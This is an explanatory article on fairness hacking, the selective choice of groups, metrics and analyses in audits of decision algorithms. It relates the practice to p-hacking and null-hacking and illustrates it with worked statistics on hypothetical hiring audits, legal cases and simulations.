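# Fairness hacking as an extension of p-hacking: selective reporting of significant and non-significant fairness results

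## What p-hacking is and how it carries over to fairness audits

A fairness audit tests whether an algorithm treats or affects demographic groups differently. Employers, courts, hospitals and lenders use algorithms to score people, and an audit of one usually produces a few numbers, such as the shares of women and men the algorithm selects. Fairness hacking means choosing which groups to compare and which numbers to compute so that the algorithm appears fair, or unfair, as the investigator wishes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named the practice in *Fairness Hacking* and modelled the concept on p-hacking, which is trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result. Unlike a p-hacker, who always wants a significant result, an auditor may well want a non-significant one.

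### The statistics of one small audit

A hypothetical company uses an algorithm to screen job applicants. One hundred men and 100 women apply, and the algorithm advances 50 of the men and 38 of the women to an interview, so the two selection rates differ by 12 percentage points. Sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic whose groups the audit compares.

A gap in one batch of applicants could be luck, even if the algorithm advances men and women at the same rate in the long run. The null hypothesis is that there is no long-run gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. For advancement rates of 50 and 38 out of 100, the standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.087, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly 9 batches out of 100. The auditor compares the p-value with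 the significance level, or alpha, which is the accepted chance of declaring a gap when none exists and is usually 5%. Since 0.087 is larger than 0.05, the gap is not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the algorithm is fair. A test's power is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists, and it depends heavily on the number of applicants. Suppose the algorithm advances 50% of men and 38% of women in the long run. An audit of this size, with 100 of each, would reach significance only about 40% of the time, while one with 400 of each would do so about 93% of the time.

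A confidence interval makes the same uncertainty visible. It gives a range of long-run gaps that fit the data reasonably well, and the usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true gap in about 95 of every 100 audits. A selection rate $p$ in a group of $n$ people has a variance of $v = p(1-p)/n$, which measures how much the rate would move from batch to batch by luck. With the subscript 1 for men and 2 for women, the simplest version of the interval is

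$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}$$

For the invented company, this comes to 12 points plus or minus 13.7, an interval from −1.7 to 25.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the company could truthfully announce that the audit found no statistically significant difference between men and women. A rejected applicant's lawyer could also truthfully say that the data are consistent with a gap of 25 points. Auditors often leave the interval out. Meding and Hagendorff found that very few fairness studies report one, and in 2023 they knew of no standard fairness software that computed one by default.

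### P-hacking and researcher degrees of freedom

The 5% guarantee holds for one test, chosen before anyone sees the data. If an algorithm treats everyone alike and an auditor tests it for gaps on ten unrelated attributes, the chance of finding at least one significant gap is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Reporting that one gap and leaving out the other nine tests is p-hacking.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, demonstrated the problem with an experiment whose conclusion had to be false. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistical methods legitimate, but the result came from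 choices that an ordinary write-up would not mention. Simmons and colleagues called such choices researcher degrees of freedom. They include when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for, and an investigator may make all of them after seeing results.

They then measured how much each freedom raised the false-positive rate, using 15,000 simulated samples in which no effect existed. A single test chosen in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when a researcher could pick between two correlated outcome measures or their average, and to 7.7% when the researcher could add ten more subjects per group if the first test was not significant. Freedom over whether and how to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%.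 With all four freedoms together, the rate was 60.7%.

P-hacking doesn't require an intent to deceive. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right analysis and a wish for a particular result. In about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each cutoff was defensible, so a researcher can sincerely come to believe that the one that gives significance is correct. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later admitted that they had themselves dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They wrote that everyone knew this was wrong, but in the way that jaywalking is wrong, until simulations showed it was "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

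Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that an investigator who runs only one test can still overstate the evidence. Write $y$ for the data and $\varphi$ for all the choices that go into an analysis. A planned test is $T(y;\varphi)$, with $\varphi$ fixed in advance. Somebody who fishes computes the test for many values of $\varphi$ and reports the best. The case in between is $T(y;\varphi(y))$, a single test whose details depend on the data. For example, an auditor might notice in a company's records that few women over 40 got through, and test only that gap. Had the data been different, the auditor would have noticed and tested a gap for young men instead, or for applicants with foreign degrees. The p-value doesn't account for the tests the auditor would have run on other data, so it overstates the evidence. Researchers often reply that they made only one comparison.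 Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, answered that this is no defence if the data influenced which comparison they made.

Gelman and Loken also came to regret the spread of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking". The terms suggest that a researcher deliberately tried one analysis after another, so researchers who know they didn't do this conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them. An auditor can produce the same distortion in good faith, but "fairness hacking" also suggests intent, probably more strongly, since the subtitle of Meding and Hagendorff's paper calls it a "malicious practice".

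### Several definitions of fairness, one set of applicants

The selection-rate gap is only one fairness metric, meaning a number that expresses one definition of fairness. Several others also require knowing who deserved to be selected. Suppose independent reviewers assess all 200 applications and judge 60 of the men and 48 of the women qualified. The algorithm had advanced 45 qualified and 5 unqualified men, and 36 qualified and 2 unqualified women. Here are five common metrics computed from those figures.

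| Metric | What it compares | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Share of all applicants who advance | 50% | 38% | 12 points lower for women |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 1.00 | 0.76 | Below 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants who advance | 75% (45 of 60) | 75% (36 of 48) | No gap |
| Error-rate gap | Share of all applicants whom the algorithm wrongly advances or wrongly rejects | 20% | 14% | 6 points lower for women |
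| Predictive parity | Share of advancing applicants who are qualified | 90% (45 of 50) | 95% (36 of 38) | About 5 points higher for women |

The 0.8 in the second row comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule doesn't account for sample size. The invented company fails it with a ratio of 0.76, even though the gap in the same data was not significant. Two more women selected for interviews would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80.

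All five rows are arithmetically correct, but they support different conclusions. The algorithm disadvantages women by selection rate, treats qualified men and women the same by equal opportunity, and makes fewer mistakes about women than about men by error rate. The last row is open to argument. A woman who advances is slightly more likely to be qualified than a man who advances, which could mean that the algorithm holds women to a higher standard.

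More data would not settle the disagreement. With a hundred times as many applicants in the same proportions, the 12-point selection gap would be beyond doubt and the equal-opportunity gap would still be zero. The cause is that 60% of the men and 48% of the women are qualified. When groups differ in this way and the algorithm makes some mistakes, it cannot equalise everything at once. Meding and Hagendorff cite the best-known result of this kind, the "impossibility theorem" of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan from 2016. In their summary, no algorithm can achieve equal selection rates, equal error rates among the qualified and the unqualified, and predictive parity all together. (The exceptions are special cases, such as perfect prediction with equal shares of qualified people.)

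### From p-hacking to fairness hacking

Standard definitions of p-hacking cover only one direction. Even the broad definition in *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) includes only measures that turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. Meding and Hagendorff call fairness hacking "an extended version of p-hacking" because the direction depends on who is investigating. In their example, a company would like a non-significant result because it gives no sign of discrimination. Other investigators may want a significant result.

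The paper is inconsistent about whether fairness hacking includes exaggerating unfairness as well as hiding it. Its subtitle, abstract and opening definition cover only hiding unfairness, and the 2024 version in *Philosophy & Technology*, *Fairness hacking*, keeps that abstract. But a short passage on the step from p-hacking to fairness hacking covers both. Near the end, the paper also describes calling an algorithm unfair based on one metric, without mentioning the others, as a distortion. The two-sided account is more useful because someone trying to show that an algorithm is unfair has the same choices as someone trying to show that it is fair.

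Meding and Hagendorff divide the practice into two types. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the investigator keeps one metric and chooses which attributes or groups to report. Suppose 80 of the company's applicants are over 40, and the algorithm advances 28 of them (35%) and 60 of the 120 younger applicants (50%). That gap has a p-value of 0.036. An auditor who hopes for a clean result can report only the comparison by sex, which has a p-value of 0.087, while one who hopes to find discrimination can report only the comparison by age. Meding and Hagendorff treat this as a multiple comparisons problem, which they illustrate with simulated people and US medical survey data. They recommend standard remedies such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten attributes, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005 and the age gap is no longer significant, so the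 correction does not guard against an auditor who hopes to find nothing.

In inter-metric fairness hacking, the groups stay fixed and the investigator chooses the metric. Using the same 200 people, the company's vendor can truthfully report that qualified men and qualified women advance at the same rate, 75%, while a rejected woman can truthfully report that women's selection rate is 76% of men's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

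Meding and Hagendorff argue that this second type differs from anything in classic p-hacking, because the right test statistic depends on how the data are distributed, whereas demographic parity (equal selection rates) and predictive parity are equally valid from a purely statistical viewpoint. This slightly overstates the difference. A psychologist who measures both how much people like a product and what they would pay for it, then reports whichever measure worked, is also choosing among definitions, and Simmons and colleagues simulated that case. But the psychologist's two measures are usually meant to capture one underlying effect, so they should agree in a large enough study. Fairness metrics can conflict however large the sample is, and a stricter significance threshold doesn't fix that. Meding and Hagendorff accordingly describe the countermeasures to inter-metric hacking as still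 in their infancy. Their main advice is to choose the metric in advance and justify it, for instance from a theory of justice.

The two types leave out some choices that auditors make, such as which test data to use and what settings to run the system under. These choices are also fairness hacking if the investigator makes them to get a particular result. Fairness hacking differs from falsifying data or a model's answers because every reported figure is genuine. Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025), in *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, similarly separate questionable research practices from fraud.

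### Who may want which result

A vendor of screening software normally wants to find no significant gap, because evidence of discrimination costs sales and invites lawsuits. Meding and Hagendorff name commercial or social pressure to present unbiased models as a possible motive for fairness hacking. The same vendor wants to find a significant gap when it tests a competitor's product or tries to show how much its new version improves on the old one.

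A public agency or an employer that has deployed the system mostly shares the vendor's incentives, because it has paid for the algorithm, made decisions with it, and may have to answer for them. An agency that wants to get out of the contract, however, might welcome an unfavorable result. A claimant, such as a rejected applicant who sues, needs to show a gap for a group he or she belongs to. The claimant therefore has a reason to search across attributes, and across subgroups within them, until he or she finds such a gap.

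Journalists usually have a story only if an algorithm discriminates, though an analysis that clears a notorious system is also news. Academics face the same pressure that produced p-hacking, since journals mostly reward positive results, and in this field the positive result is often a finding of bias. Researchers who propose a method for removing bias have an incentive to find both bias and its absence, because their paper looks best with a large gap before the method is applied and no gap after.

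Regulators can have reasons to favor either result. An enforcement office that has opened a case would like the audit to support it, while an office that approved the system, or wrote the rules for its use, has some reason to hope the audit finds no significant unfairness.

These incentives give people reasons to prefer one answer, but they are not evidence that anyone acted on that preference. A vendor with a clean audit may simply have a fair algorithm. Meding and Hagendorff waver on this point. They call the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but later in the same paper they write that they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. An auditor with no stake in the outcome can still run into the problem that Gelman and Loken described, because the data can influence the choice of analysis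 even when there is no incentive.

### Earlier names for hacking toward a null result

Researchers in other fields had already noticed that people sometimes want a non-significant result. John Protzko called the pursuit of such results "null-hacking" in a June 2018 preprint and described it as a lurking problem in the open science movement. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, applied the term to replicators who are motivated to find null results. A failure to replicate a famous finding gets more attention than a success, which gives replicators an incentive to find null results, much as original researchers have an incentive to find significant ones. Bryan and colleagues said they were describing this incentive, not the motives of most replicators. They also pointed out that some choices that favour a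 null result, such as an unnecessarily strict significance criterion, look rigorous, and that researchers can announce them in advance.

The other name, "reverse p-hacking", comes from biology. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, looked at experiments that randomly assign animals to a treatment or control group. Experimenters want the groups to be alike in everything else, such as body size, so a significant difference is unwelcome. Chuard and colleagues surveyed the published literature for signs of this preference and distinguished two ways of acting on it. Reverse p-hacking means adjusting the data or the analysis until the difference is no longer significant, and selective reporting means leaving out the unwelcome test. Intra-metric fairness hacking covers both. The auditor who reports the result for sex and omits the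 one for age is reporting selectively, and one who redraws the age bands until the gap is no longer significant is reverse p-hacking.

They presented the concept as new to their knowledge, seven months after Protzko's preprint, and glossaries adopted their term. Ross's *Reverse p-hacking*, an entry for the research-training project FORRT, credits them and defines the practice as using researcher degrees of freedom to make "accepting the null hypothesis" more likely. That wording repeats a common mistake, because a p-value above 0.05 is not grounds for accepting the null hypothesis, least of all in an audit with 40% power. Broader definitions have since appeared. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, describes the misuse of researcher degrees of freedom as aiming at "statistically significant and/or favorable results",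 which would already cover a vendor misusing them to get a clean audit.

Meding and Hagendorff's 2023 preprint cites neither Protzko nor Chuard and colleagues, and it contrasts the wish for a non-significant result with p-hacking. It adds to the earlier accounts by describing a dispute in which one party wants a significant result and another wants a non-significant one, for the same algorithm and often from the same data. The parties can also choose how to define "fair".

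## Theory: error rates when a null result is the one wanted

An audit can go wrong by declaring a gap that does not exist (a Type I error) or by missing one that does (a Type II error). P-hacking in its usual form produces Type I errors. An auditor who wants a clean result for an unfair algorithm needs a Type II error, which is easier to produce because the significance level limits Type I errors to 5% per test, while nothing forces an auditor to limit Type II errors. This section calls an auditor who wants a significant gap a gap-seeker and one who wants a non-significant result a null-seeker.

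### How often a search succeeds

Suppose a gap-seeker tests a fair algorithm on $k$ independent attributes. Each test correctly finds nothing with probability $1-\alpha$, and all $k$ do so with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$, which gives

$$P(\text{at least one significant result} \mid \text{no gap anywhere}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

Now suppose the algorithm has a real gap on every attribute, and a null-seeker runs the same tests. Each test detects its gap with a probability equal to its power, and all $k$ detect theirs with probability $(\text{power})^k$. So

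$$P(\text{at least one non-significant result} \mid \text{a gap everywhere}) = 1-(\text{power})^k$$

A researcher who runs five independent tests at an alpha of 5% has about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant gap when no real gaps exist. If there is a real gap in every test and each test has 80% power, a researcher who wants a null result has about a 67% chance of getting at least one.

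| Independent tests | Gap-seeker, no gap anywhere | Null-seeker, gaps everywhere, 80% power | Null-seeker, gaps everywhere, 40% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 84% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Each formula describes the hardest case for the person searching. If the algorithm has gaps on some attributes but not others, someone who wants to report either a gap or no gap can choose an attribute for which that result is true.

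Drug trials involve the same arithmetic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), gives the example of a trial that must succeed on two independent outcomes, each with 80% power. An effective drug succeeds on both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36% of the time it fails on at least one, which is the kind of result a null-seeker wants. The FDA also counts only false positives in the drug's favour, which have a probability of 2.5% per test. The chance of at least one in ten independent tests is then 22%, compared with 40% if false positives in either direction count. The 22% figure also applies to a claimant who needs a gap against their own side of each comparison.

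Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, point out that four studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, will all be significant only 41% of the time, so mixed results are normal. Their method can also be used to measure how much evidence a researcher who wants a null result can hide. Suppose an algorithm has a gap on all five attributes or on none, and four of five tests come out significant. A significant result is 16 times as likely if the gaps exist (0.80/0.05), and a non-significant one is 4.75 times as likely if they don't (0.95/0.20). Together the five results favour the existence of gaps by $16^4/4.75$, or about 13,800 to 1. If the researcher publishes only the non-significant result, the published evidence favours the absence of gaps by 4.75 to 1.

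Tests in a real audit are seldom independent, since they usually use the same applicants and the attributes overlap. Positively correlated tests tend to succeed or fail together, so searching through them is less likely to produce the wanted result. Five perfectly correlated tests would amount to one test, and the probabilities would fall to 5% for the gap-seeker and 20% for the null-seeker. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of test statistics, they are about 18% and 49%. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, therefore treats the gap-seeker's formula as an upper bound. The null-seeker's formula is not an upper bound, because negatively correlated tests would push the chance of a miss above 67%.

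In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt separate the strategies that generate many p-values from the rule for deciding which to report, such as "report the smallest". A researcher who wants a null result can use the same strategies and report the largest p-value.

### A null result without a search

A researcher who wants a non-significant result for an unfair algorithm can run one planned test on too few people to detect the gap reliably. A small sample doesn't help a researcher who wants to report a gap in a fair algorithm, because one planned test gives a false alarm only 5% of the time at any sample size. That researcher has to search through multiple tests.

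Take a second hypothetical company, whose algorithm advances 50% of men and 40% of women. With $n$ people in each group and an overall rate of 45%, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.50-0.40}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55/n}}$$

and the gap is significant if $z$ exceeds 1.96. With 100 people per group, $z$ is about 1.4 and the p-value about 0.16. With 1,000 per group, $z$ is about 4.5, and luck alone would produce so large a gap about seven times in a million. The gap is 10 points and the impact ratio 0.80 in both audits.

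If those are also the algorithm's long-run rates, an audit of 100 men and 100 women has about 29% power. The null-seeker therefore gets the wanted result 71% of the time on the first and only test, and about 83% of the time with 50 of each. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample an audit needs. For two groups of equal size it reduces to

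$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

per group, where 1.96 corresponds to an alpha of 5% and 0.84 to 80% power. For this company the answer is about 385 men and 385 women. A large total doesn't help if one group is small: 1,000 men and 50 women give about as inconclusive a result as 100 of each.

If the audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 women is split into ten departments, each with 100 men and 100 women and the same selection rates as the full audit, the p-value in every department is 0.16. The company can then truthfully report that no department has a significant gap. A reader who saw all ten results should be alarmed, because ten gaps would all point the same way by luck only about once in 500 times. In practice, the gaps would vary between departments. On average, about three of the ten would be significant, and all ten would be non-significant only about 3%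 of the time, so someone who relies on splitting to get a null result usually has to leave some departments out of the report as well.

Bielby and Coukos (2007), in *"Statistical Dueling" With Unconventional Weapons*, describe US employment class actions in which the plaintiffs' experts pool data across a company while the defendants' experts analyse each unit separately. They attribute the pooling partly to courts giving more weight to statistical significance than to the size of a disparity. Using simulated data, they argue that the defendants' approach is in some circumstances "guaranteed to support the defendant's position".

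Separate analysis can also be justified. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, a Massachusetts case about police promotion exams, most cities had only about 40 to 50 candidates, and the plaintiffs wanted to combine data across cities and years. According to the law firm Ancel Glink (2015), the trial court refused, partly because each city can promote only its own officers. The objection was reasonable, but the separate samples were too small for a proper statistical analysis.

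### Which way each choice pushes

The choices that an auditor makes besides sample size can also push in either direction.

| Choice | Toward a significant gap | Toward a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Test so many people that a trivial gap is significant | Test so few that a large gap is not |
| Stopping time | Keep testing until p falls below 0.05 | Stop before p falls below 0.05 |
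| Merging or splitting groups | Merge units that share a gap, or search small subgroups for a large one | Split until each group is small, or merge groups whose gaps cancel |
| Exclusions | Drop successful members of the disadvantaged group | Drop its unsuccessful members |
| Control variables | Leave out legitimate reasons for a difference | Add variables that overlap with the sensitive attribute |
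| One- or two-sided test | Use a one-sided test in the direction of the observed gap | Use a two-sided test, or a one-sided test in the other direction |
| Number of tests | Run many without correction and report a significant one | Run many and report a non-significant one, or correct for all of them |

**Stopping time.** If the second company's rates hold steady at 50% and 40%, the p-value is 0.057 after 180 people per group and 0.044 after 200. A null-seeker watching the results can stop at 180. If a gap-seeker audits a fair algorithm, testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. A gap-seeker who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually, but a null-seeker's task gets harder with each new applicant. Ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. *Sequential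 Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) proposes audits designed for data that arrive over time.

**Merging and splitting.** Suppose an algorithm advances 50% of men, 60% of younger women and 40% of older women, and the two groups of women are equally large. Merging them gives women a rate of 50%, so there is no gap by sex. Splitting can also hide a gap, because no gap can be significant if a group is small enough. If an algorithm selects half of all applicants, a subgroup of four people can't produce a significant result at the 5% level even if the algorithm rejects all four, since that would happen by chance one time in 16. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and selection rates. An auditor who crosses sex with race, age and disability can reach it quickly.

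When a p-value is near 0.05, excluding a few people can change whether the result is significant. With 200 men and 200 women, removing two rejected women (as incomplete applications, say) moves the p-value from 0.044 to 0.054. With 180 of each, removing one successful woman moves it from 0.057 to 0.049. Some exclusions are unintentional. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that people may decline to state their race or sex, and that the share of missing labels can differ between groups.

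**Control variables.** Suppose the second company has two departments, one that advances 60% of applicants and one that advances 20%, with the same rates for men and women in each. If 750 of 1,000 men apply to the easier department but only 500 of 1,000 women do, the company as a whole advances 50% of men and 40% of women. Controlling for department removes the gap. This is the right analysis if applicants freely chose where to apply, but it is misleading if recruiters steered women toward the harder department, and the p-value can't be used to tell which happened.

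An audit that leaves out a legitimate explanation produces false positives more often as the sample grows. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulated audits of fair decisions across cities, where harmless geographic clustering affected the outcomes. An audit model that ignored the clustering wrongly flagged 11.0% of fair cities with 400 cases, 16.4% with 800 and 21.4% with 1,600. The correct model's rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

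Adding controls can also make a gap non-significant without shrinking it. In a regression, controls that predict a share $R^2$ of the variation in sex multiply the gap's standard error by $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$. With 400 men and 400 women, the second company's 10-point gap has a p-value of 0.0045. Controls that predict 53% of the variation in sex but are otherwise unrelated to selection would leave the gap unchanged and raise the p-value to 0.051.

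The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2026, *Meta-statistics*) believes something similar happened in a 2017 study of autism and antidepressant use in pregnancy. The first analysis put the rate of autism among exposed children at 1.59 times that of others, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.17. After a different adjustment, the estimate was 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. The researchers concluded that exposure "was not associated" with autism, although the estimate had risen slightly. Greenland calls this "null hacking" but doesn't argue that the drugs cause autism. Reporting a 61% higher rate as no association isn't justified, though the second adjustment may have been a sincere attempt to deal with confounding.

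**One- or two-sided tests.** A two-sided test checks for a gap in either direction, and a one-sided test checks in only one. With 150 men and 150 women at the same rates, the two-sided p-value is 0.082 and the one-sided p-value for a gap against women is 0.041. Someone who wants to find a gap and switches to the one-sided test after seeing that women did worse doubles the chance of a false alarm. The usual safeguard, which the FDA describes, is to halve alpha to 2.5% for a one-sided test, which removes the advantage of switching.

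### Corrections for multiple comparisons favour the null-seeker

With five tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. For a researcher who wants to find a gap, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from 23% to 5%, but it also reduces the power of each test from 80% to about 59%. If real gaps exist in all five tests, a researcher who wants a null result becomes more likely to get at least one, with the chance rising from 67% to 93%.

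Correcting for multiple tests helps someone who wants a null result even more when they split the data. Without the correction, all ten departments came out non-significant only about 3% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 for the ten tests raises this to about 43%, and the person can publish every result and describe the analysis as conservative.

Someone who wants a null result can also add more tests. With 400 people per group, the second company's p-value of 0.0045 is significant after correcting for 11 tests but not for 12. Adding a few attributes on which nobody suspects a problem would therefore make the gap by sex non-significant. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists the choice of tests and correction method among the freedoms that remain after a researcher agrees to correct. In real data, Meding and Hagendorff found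 that correcting for 134 attributes made the race gaps on two metrics non-significant. They present this as the correction working as intended, which is right if those gaps arose by chance, but a company could use the same correction to make a real gap non-significant.

Drug regulators have faced this problem with side effects, where the manufacturer hopes to find no difference. The FDA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) accepts corrections for multiple safety tests but adds that "the Type II error is usually of more concern". Greenland goes further and describes multiple-comparison adjustments as a way to prevent unwanted small p-values.

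Corrections for multiple testing favour someone who wants a null result only if the sample size stays fixed. An auditor who plans five tests at a threshold of 0.01 can restore 80% power by recruiting about 572 people per group instead of 385. The FDA recommends this kind of adjustment when a trial uses a stricter alpha. Drug companies have good reason to follow the advice, because low power reduces their chance of showing that a drug works. A vendor that hopes for a clean audit has no such incentive, so someone else would have to require the larger sample.

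Whether an auditor needs to correct for multiple tests also depends on the claim. Rubin points out that the claim "the algorithm discriminates against at least one of these five groups" needs a correction, because any one of five tests could support it. The claim that it discriminates against all five needs no correction, because every test must be significant. More controversially, Rubin holds that a claim about women alone doesn't need one either, even if the auditor also tested four other groups and didn't report the results. On this view, the other tests don't change the 5% chance of a false alarm in the test for women.

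The arithmetic is right for a test of women on its own. But if the auditor chose to write about women because that test came out significant, the whole procedure had a 23% chance of falsely reporting a disadvantage for some group. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias the wider conclusions people draw, but denies that it inflates the error rate of the reported test. A clear advantage of his rule is that, if the question is whether the algorithm disadvantages women, the threshold stays at 5% regardless of what else the auditor tested, so an auditor who wants a null result has no excuse for adding irrelevant attributes.

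### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness

Statisticians have long warned against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference. Greenland quotes Karl Pearson, who complained in 1906 that casual readers took non-significance as "a denial of all differentiation, and this may be disastrous". *Too good to be false* (2017) similarly concluded that the non-significant replications in a large project that repeated psychology experiments do not justify strong claims that the effects are absent.

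The strength of the evidence from a non-significant result depends on the test's power. By Lakens and Etz's method, a non-significant result from 100 men and 100 women is only about 1.3 times as likely if there is no gap as if there is a 10-point gap (0.95/0.71), so it provides almost no evidence that the gap is absent. With 1,000 of each, the ratio would be about 175, because an audit of that size would very rarely miss a 10-point gap. Even that audit would provide little evidence about a one-point gap, which takes about 39,000 people per group to detect with 80% power.

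Searching several tests for the wanted result weakens the evidence further. With 80% power, a non-significant result from one planned test is 4.75 times as likely if there is no gap as if there is one. If the auditor could pick a non-significant result from five independent tests, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, because the auditor would almost always find one if there were no gaps and would find one 67% of the time if there were gaps in all five. For an auditor who wants to find a gap, picking a significant result from five tests lowers the ratio in favour of gaps from 16 to about 4.4.

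The standard null hypothesis also puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a gap. Singh and colleagues note that an internal auditor might prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that rejecting the null would support the claim that the model is fair. Equivalence tests work this way, so low power no longer helps the company and instead makes it harder to show that its model is fair.

### Whether effect size should decide instead

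A critic could fairly say that auditors should judge a gap by its size rather than its statistical significance. Women at the second company face the same 10-point gap whether the auditor samples 100 or 1,000 of them, and splitting the company into ten identical departments leaves a 10-point gap in each. Size is also evidence about the cause. The National Academies explain the four-fifths rule by noting that larger disparities are less likely to be due entirely to non-discriminatory factors.

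Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* explains that US appeals courts disagree about whether small disparities should count. In one case, the Boston police tested officers and cadets for cocaine. Quimbee's case summary, *Jones v. City of Boston*, reports 30 positives among 10,835 white people tested and 55 among 4,222 Black people tested. The difference was more than seven standard deviations, but the city argued that it had no practical significance. Black officers passed 99% as often as white officers, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but they failed 4.7 times as often, so an argument from effect size depends on which ratio is reported.

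The appeals court declined to require practical significance. According to Maatman and Riley (2014), one of its reasons was that the statistical significance requirement already screens out many small impacts, because proving them takes large samples. It does, but it also screens out large impacts at small employers. Meding and Hagendorff recommend considering only gaps that are both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Their rule guards against overreacting to trivial gaps, but it also makes it easier to report no gap, because failing either test is enough.

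Selection also distorts the estimated size of a gap. In ten independent comparisons with 100 people per group and no real gap, the estimates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the largest gap in a chosen direction will average about 11 points. If every comparison instead has a real gap of 10 points, the smallest estimate will average slightly below zero. Someone who reports only the estimate they prefer can therefore show a double-digit gap for a fair algorithm or near-equality for an unfair one, without mentioning a p-value.

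Publishing only significant results has a similar effect. The blog Replication Index notes that observed effects selected for significance are typically larger than the true effects. With 100 people per group, a gap must reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, the significant estimates average about 18 points and the non-significant ones about 7. A reader who sees only significant estimates will therefore tend to overestimate the gap, while one who sees only non-significant estimates will tend to underestimate it.

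A fixed cutoff for effect size can make a gap-seeker's search easier than a significance test does. If an algorithm selects 45% of men and 45% of women, an audit of 100 of each will put women below the four-fifths line about 8% of the time. Over ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such failure is about 56%, compared with 22% for a significant gap in the same direction. Larger samples make false failures of the cutoff less likely, but they don't change a gap-seeker's odds of finding a significant gap where none exists. They also make it much harder for a null-seeker to pass off a real gap as equality. With 1,000 people per group, the smallest of ten estimates of a real 10-point gap would average between 6 and 7 points.

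## Simulations and reanalyses: choosing the groups and the metric to report

Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated fairness hacking with two small simulations and a reanalysis of US medical survey data. In each case, they could support opposite conclusions about whether the same algorithm was fair. These conclusions conflict for different reasons, and some conflict because of badly chosen metrics rather than real disagreement about fairness.

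### A thousand random attributes

In the first simulation, Meding and Hagendorff created 100 people and an algorithm that is right about 75% of them. They gave each person 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, which could stand for distinctions such as young or elderly, villager or townsperson. Nothing connects the attributes to the algorithm's decisions, so the algorithm is fair on all of them by design. They then plotted the gap between the two groups on every attribute for error rate, equal opportunity and statistical parity (their name for the selection-rate gap).

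The gaps centre on zero but spread widely. Each attribute splits the 100 people into two groups of about 50, and the 25 or so people whom the algorithm gets wrong rarely divide evenly between them. The standard deviation of the error-rate gap is

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 0.087$$

or 8.7 percentage points. About 950 of the 1,000 gaps should therefore lie within 17 points of zero and about 50 outside. The largest will typically be around 30 points, for example an error rate of 40% in one group and 10% in the other. Equal opportunity is noisier still because it uses only the people who deserved a favourable decision. If that is half of them, the standard deviation rises to about 12 points.

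Meding and Hagendorff illustrate this with two loan applicants, Alice and Bob, who search the attributes and each find one on which the algorithm seems biased against them. Meding and Hagendorff found a similar spread with the Theil index, which measures how unevenly the algorithm's mistakes distribute benefits, and with consistency, which measures whether similar people get similar decisions. Both metrics compare individuals as well as groups.

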